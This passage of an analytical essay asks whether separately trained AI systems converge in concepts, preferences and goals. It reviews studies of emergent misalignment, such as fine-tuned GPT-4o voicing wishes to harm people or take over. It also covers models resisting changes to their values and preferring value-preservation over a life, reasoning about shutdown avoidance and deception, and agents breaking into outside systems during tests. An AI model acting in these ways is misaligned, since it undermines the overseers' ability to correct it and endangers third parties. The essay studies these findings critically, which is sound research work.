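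The rest of the study compares the effects of changing AI designs with those of mutations. Spiro collected 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or altered one part of a network. Removing the part completely made performance worse in 68% of cases and better in 13%, whereas only 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial in the organisms he compared. He attributes the difference to deliberate design.

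But none of the 140 experiments Spiro collected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. He attributes this gap to the first set containing only removals. If it did, about 17% of the removals in the second set must have improved performance, so the type of change cannot explain the gap. The 13% figure may therefore reflect how he collected the data more than how AI designs evolve.

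Automated searches for network designs could provide better evidence of convergence. Researchers could run the same search many times from different starting designs, without passing results between runs, and record every failure and success. They could then change the hardware or the task to see which of the features that recurred across runs depended on it.

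## Do separately trained AI systems arrive at the same goals?

Language models from different developers form many of the same concepts and share some broad preferences. There is much less evidence that they share goals, and nearly all of it comes from models that are closely related because they were trained on overlapping text with similar methods.

### Training the same model again

Training a model several times with different random seeds is a parallel replay, like Lenski's 12 flasks. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their seeds. A language model reads some text and gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. To measure how far apart models A and B were on the same text, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

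KL(A, B) = Σ A(*s*) · log[A(*s*)/B(*s*)], summed over all tokens *s*

The divergence is zero when the models give identical probabilities. If A gives two possible words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and B gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. The team averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. They used five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and repeated the measurement throughout training.

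| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changed | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rose sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Fell sharply | Starting to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Rose slowly in larger models | Making better use of text from much earlier in the passage |

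The fall in the third phase is surprising, because every model's predictions were improving at the time. The seeds all learned to use context, but at first in different ways. Larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest finished training about as different from one another as they had started. The seeds' predictions were most similar on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, their predictions were less similar at the end of training than at the beginning.

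Two models that predicted text perfectly would have to agree, since both would match the true probabilities. The agreement among larger models may therefore reflect little more than their success at prediction. These models were also tiny by current standards and trained only to predict text, so the experiment does not test whether random seeds affect goals.

Another comparison across seeds relates more closely to goals. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. When they then asked it about unrelated things, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of this effect with several seeds. GPT-4o showed it again, but only two of 12 open-source models did so consistently across seeds,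 and these tended to be the larger ones. The other ten showed it in only some runs or in none. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would show it consistently runs from about 2% to 48%. The effect also appeared late, after the models had learned the coding task, so it may depend on how long developers continue the training.

### Do networks form the same concepts?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the claim that larger networks represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from images and another from text, which suggests that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory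 of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists representations common to different models as one sign that such a theory is possible.

One way to compare two networks is to take a photograph, find the ten photographs that each network represents most similarly to it, and count how many are on both lists. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of photographs at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that raw scores can rise just because networks are larger or because researchers combine comparisons across many layers. After the paper corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Stayton's simulations showed a similar problem in biology, where some species resemble each other by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that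 some of the reported similarity may come from spurious correlations, which become more numerous as networks grow.

How similar two models are also depends on which stage of their processing is compared. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models' internal representations before and after they reached a decision, on a scale where 1 means the same representation apart from rotation and overall size. The average similarity was 0.875 before the decision, when the models were encoding the question, and 0.274 after it. If goals mainly affect what a model does with information, comparing how models encode their input could easily miss a difference in goals.

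One theoretical reason to expect convergence is that fewer networks can do a hard task than an easy one. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. If a simple linear conversion turns one network's representation into the other's at two neighbouring layers, then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the individual units in the earlier layer must match one to one. Here *m* is the number of units the task requires in that layer, and *d* is the number the layer has. If the task requires 80 units, at least 80% must match in a layer of 100, and at least 8% in a layer of 1,000. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

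*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that seem to suggest the opposite. A network learned an easy feature and a hard feature of the same input perfectly, but the easy one accounted for over half of the variation in its representation and the hard one for only about 5%. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even have representations less similar to one another's than to those of networks trained on easier tasks. One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, with no simple conversion between them. If the networks had many spare units, these results do not contradict the theorem, because it guarantees very little in that case. But they mean that two networks can have similar representations without doing similar things.

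Kulveit argued in May 2026 that networks' concepts converge, but that the convergence is fragile. He expects systems to form similar concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, such as the need to compress information. A change in the architecture or the training could then make their concepts diverge. For example, image classifiers recognize apples much as people do, but an almost imperceptible change to a picture of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. A team led by Stanislav Fort trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. The changes needed to fool those classifiers made more sense to people. For instance, the change that made a cloud register as a mountain added a dark outline and turned the white of the cloud into snow.

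Kulveit worries that an AI system's concept of goodness might similarly match ours in ordinary cases but differ from ours once a powerful system tries hard to maximise goodness. He does not claim to know whether this is so, but the image classifiers show that agreement on natural examples is not enough to rule it out.

### Why shared concepts do not imply shared goals

Even systems with identical concepts could have opposite goals. A gamekeeper and a poacher both know what a pheasant is and where to find one. Two ideal agents with the utility functions *u* and −*u* can describe every outcome in the same way but rank them in reverse order.

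*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong essay, argues that goals also influence which concepts a system forms. It describes two hypothetical agents that can turn pixels black or white on a six-by-six grid. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a black square in the middle with a white border. If their programs have to be short, the first agent will probably develop the concepts of top and bottom, and the second those of middle and edge, although both see the same grid.

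A commenter defending the idea of natural abstractions replied that a sufficiently general and capable agent would need nearly all the useful concepts in its environment, whatever its goals. If so, shared concepts are almost no evidence of shared goals. Shared concepts are some evidence if the essay is right, but systems could also share them because they have the same data and the same limits on memory.

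Experiments on trained models suggest the same. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad advice about narrow subjects such as car maintenance, but not when fine-tuned on good advice. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code. All these versions came from one model and presumably kept most of its concepts, yet a little extra training greatly changed how they behaved.

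The same extra training can also leave earlier differences in place. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which stand in for human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, independence and achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (care and connection with others). The difference remained even when both had the same preference data and fine-tuning. This resembles Travisano's experiment, in which bacteria with separate histories were moved to maltose, except that here the new conditions did not erase the effect of history.

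### Do larger models have more similar preferences?

The best-known evidence that models' preferences converge comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* fitted the answers:

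P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ uses the bell curve to convert a difference into a probability. If *x* has a utility one point higher than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and their lists of utilities were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused the similarity. If so, 23 models provide much less evidence than 23 independent origins would. When the results from any two models have a correlation *r* because of what they share, *n* models are worth about

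*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. If *r* were 0.5, the 23 models would count as fewer than two.

The study also tested for some of the goals on Omohundro's list. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. They were also more averse to coercive power, while the preference for non-coercive power was moderate and did not grow with capability. The models were choosing between written descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

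In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences hold when the task changes. They asked five models to make similar choices either with no stated purpose or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, typically by a factor of about 2.5 between the contexts where it was highest and lowest.

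For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI system's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. How much these models agree therefore depends on how broadly their preferences are described. Most rank saving a life above receiving money, but their finer rankings, including those involving self-preservation, can depend on what they are writing.

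### One test on twenty models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose tasks and carry them out, because asking a model what it prefers does not show what it will do. The models generally preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems to recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually large enough for models to choose the former in 97% of direct comparisons.

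The models agreed less about longer jobs. The median correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 for the ten types of question. The typical correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for jobs from nine sectors of the economy, and some pairs of models did not agree at all. Two unrelated models ranking nine items would reach a correlation of 0.5 by chance a little under one time in ten. Chance is unlikely to explain agreement across so many pairs, but the developers' shared data and methods could explain it.

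Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers reward. For instance, the models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, although developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If nobody trained for a preference and it appears in models from ten developers, something the models have in common must produce it. The cause could be training on human writing, which contains many complaints about boring work, so the result does not show that models trained on something else would share the preference.

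*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found a shared ranking of values in models from American and Chinese developers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered everyday dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, and all three consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection. This ranking may reflect the advice the models give more than anything they pursue themselves.

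Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether preferences act as goals in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the models were pursuing the outcomes they had ranked highly, they should have written better when one of those was the prize.

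The models did not write better entries for more desirable prizes. Other models, judging without knowing the prizes, preferred the entry written for the more desirable prize 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The writing models could do better, because entries written after a direct request for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The prizes did have some effect, as the models tended to write worse when winning would fund something harmful.

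The models may have had no reason to believe that anyone would pay for the prizes, and better writing is only one way to pursue an outcome. But the experiment shows that a consistent ranking of outcomes can fail to affect a model's behaviour even when the model could easily act on it. Two models with identical rankings might therefore share no goals, at least in the sense of outcomes they steer towards.

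### One model at 16 stages of training

Reinforcement learning might produce instrumental goals because it directly rewards success. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, which had released versions from many points in the model's training.

The researchers gave each of 16 versions the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval. The tasks test whether a model reasons about avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned or deceiving people. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring at least 0.5 as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the responses.

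The developer first trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check.

| Stage | Instrumental responses | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
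| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues use the 25.0% as their baseline, but the rate had already reached 38.2% before reinforcement learning began. From there to the peak at step 200, the count rose by only six tasks, from 29 to 35. The intervals overlap heavily, and picking the highest of 13 intermediate versions tends to exaggerate a peak, so there is little evidence that reinforcement learning raised the rate.

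The later fall is much larger, from 35 tasks to nine. Compared with the 25.0% baseline, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and three started to. The paper's abstract and main text report slightly different *p*-values for this change, between 0.009 and 0.03, but all are significant by the usual standard.

The agreement between judges, which averaged 69% over the 16 versions, gives less support to the results than it seems to. In every row of the table, the share of instrumental responses and the agreement between judges add up to about 100%, as they would if Gemini had classed hardly any response as instrumental at any stage. In that case, the judges would agree more about the final model only because GPT-4o found fewer instrumental responses, and Gemini's judgments would provide no separate evidence of a fall.

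If the fall is real, it may be because checking mathematics and code gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Or the final model may have expressed instrumental reasoning less often while keeping the tendency behind it. However, the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more as reinforcement learning continues, so the limit may have cut off more of the later responses before any instrumental plan appeared.

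The result weakens the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behaviour, but it does not contradict Turner and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that already act optimally for their goals. The result is also not a replay, because the 16 versions come from a single training run, like samples frozen from one of Lenski's flasks. A larger model in the same family also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but the two models are closely related. Because the intermediate versions are public, researchers could restart training from several of them with new seeds, as Blount did with frozen bacteria, and see whether the fall happens again.

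### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. These cases are more like the anoles, whose lineages started out alike and faced similar conditions, than like independent origins of the same instrumental behaviour. The developers train on much of the same text, including text about hacking, and use similar methods to make agents persist at long tasks. Two of the cases also involved the same test contractor, so a shared fault in the test setup could explain why the agents were able to enter outside systems, but not why they did so. The agents were working on similar cybersecurity tasks, so their behaviour does not show that agents with very different final goals would do the same. We also cannot say how likely such behaviour is without knowing how many agents had a similar opportunity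 and stayed within the test.
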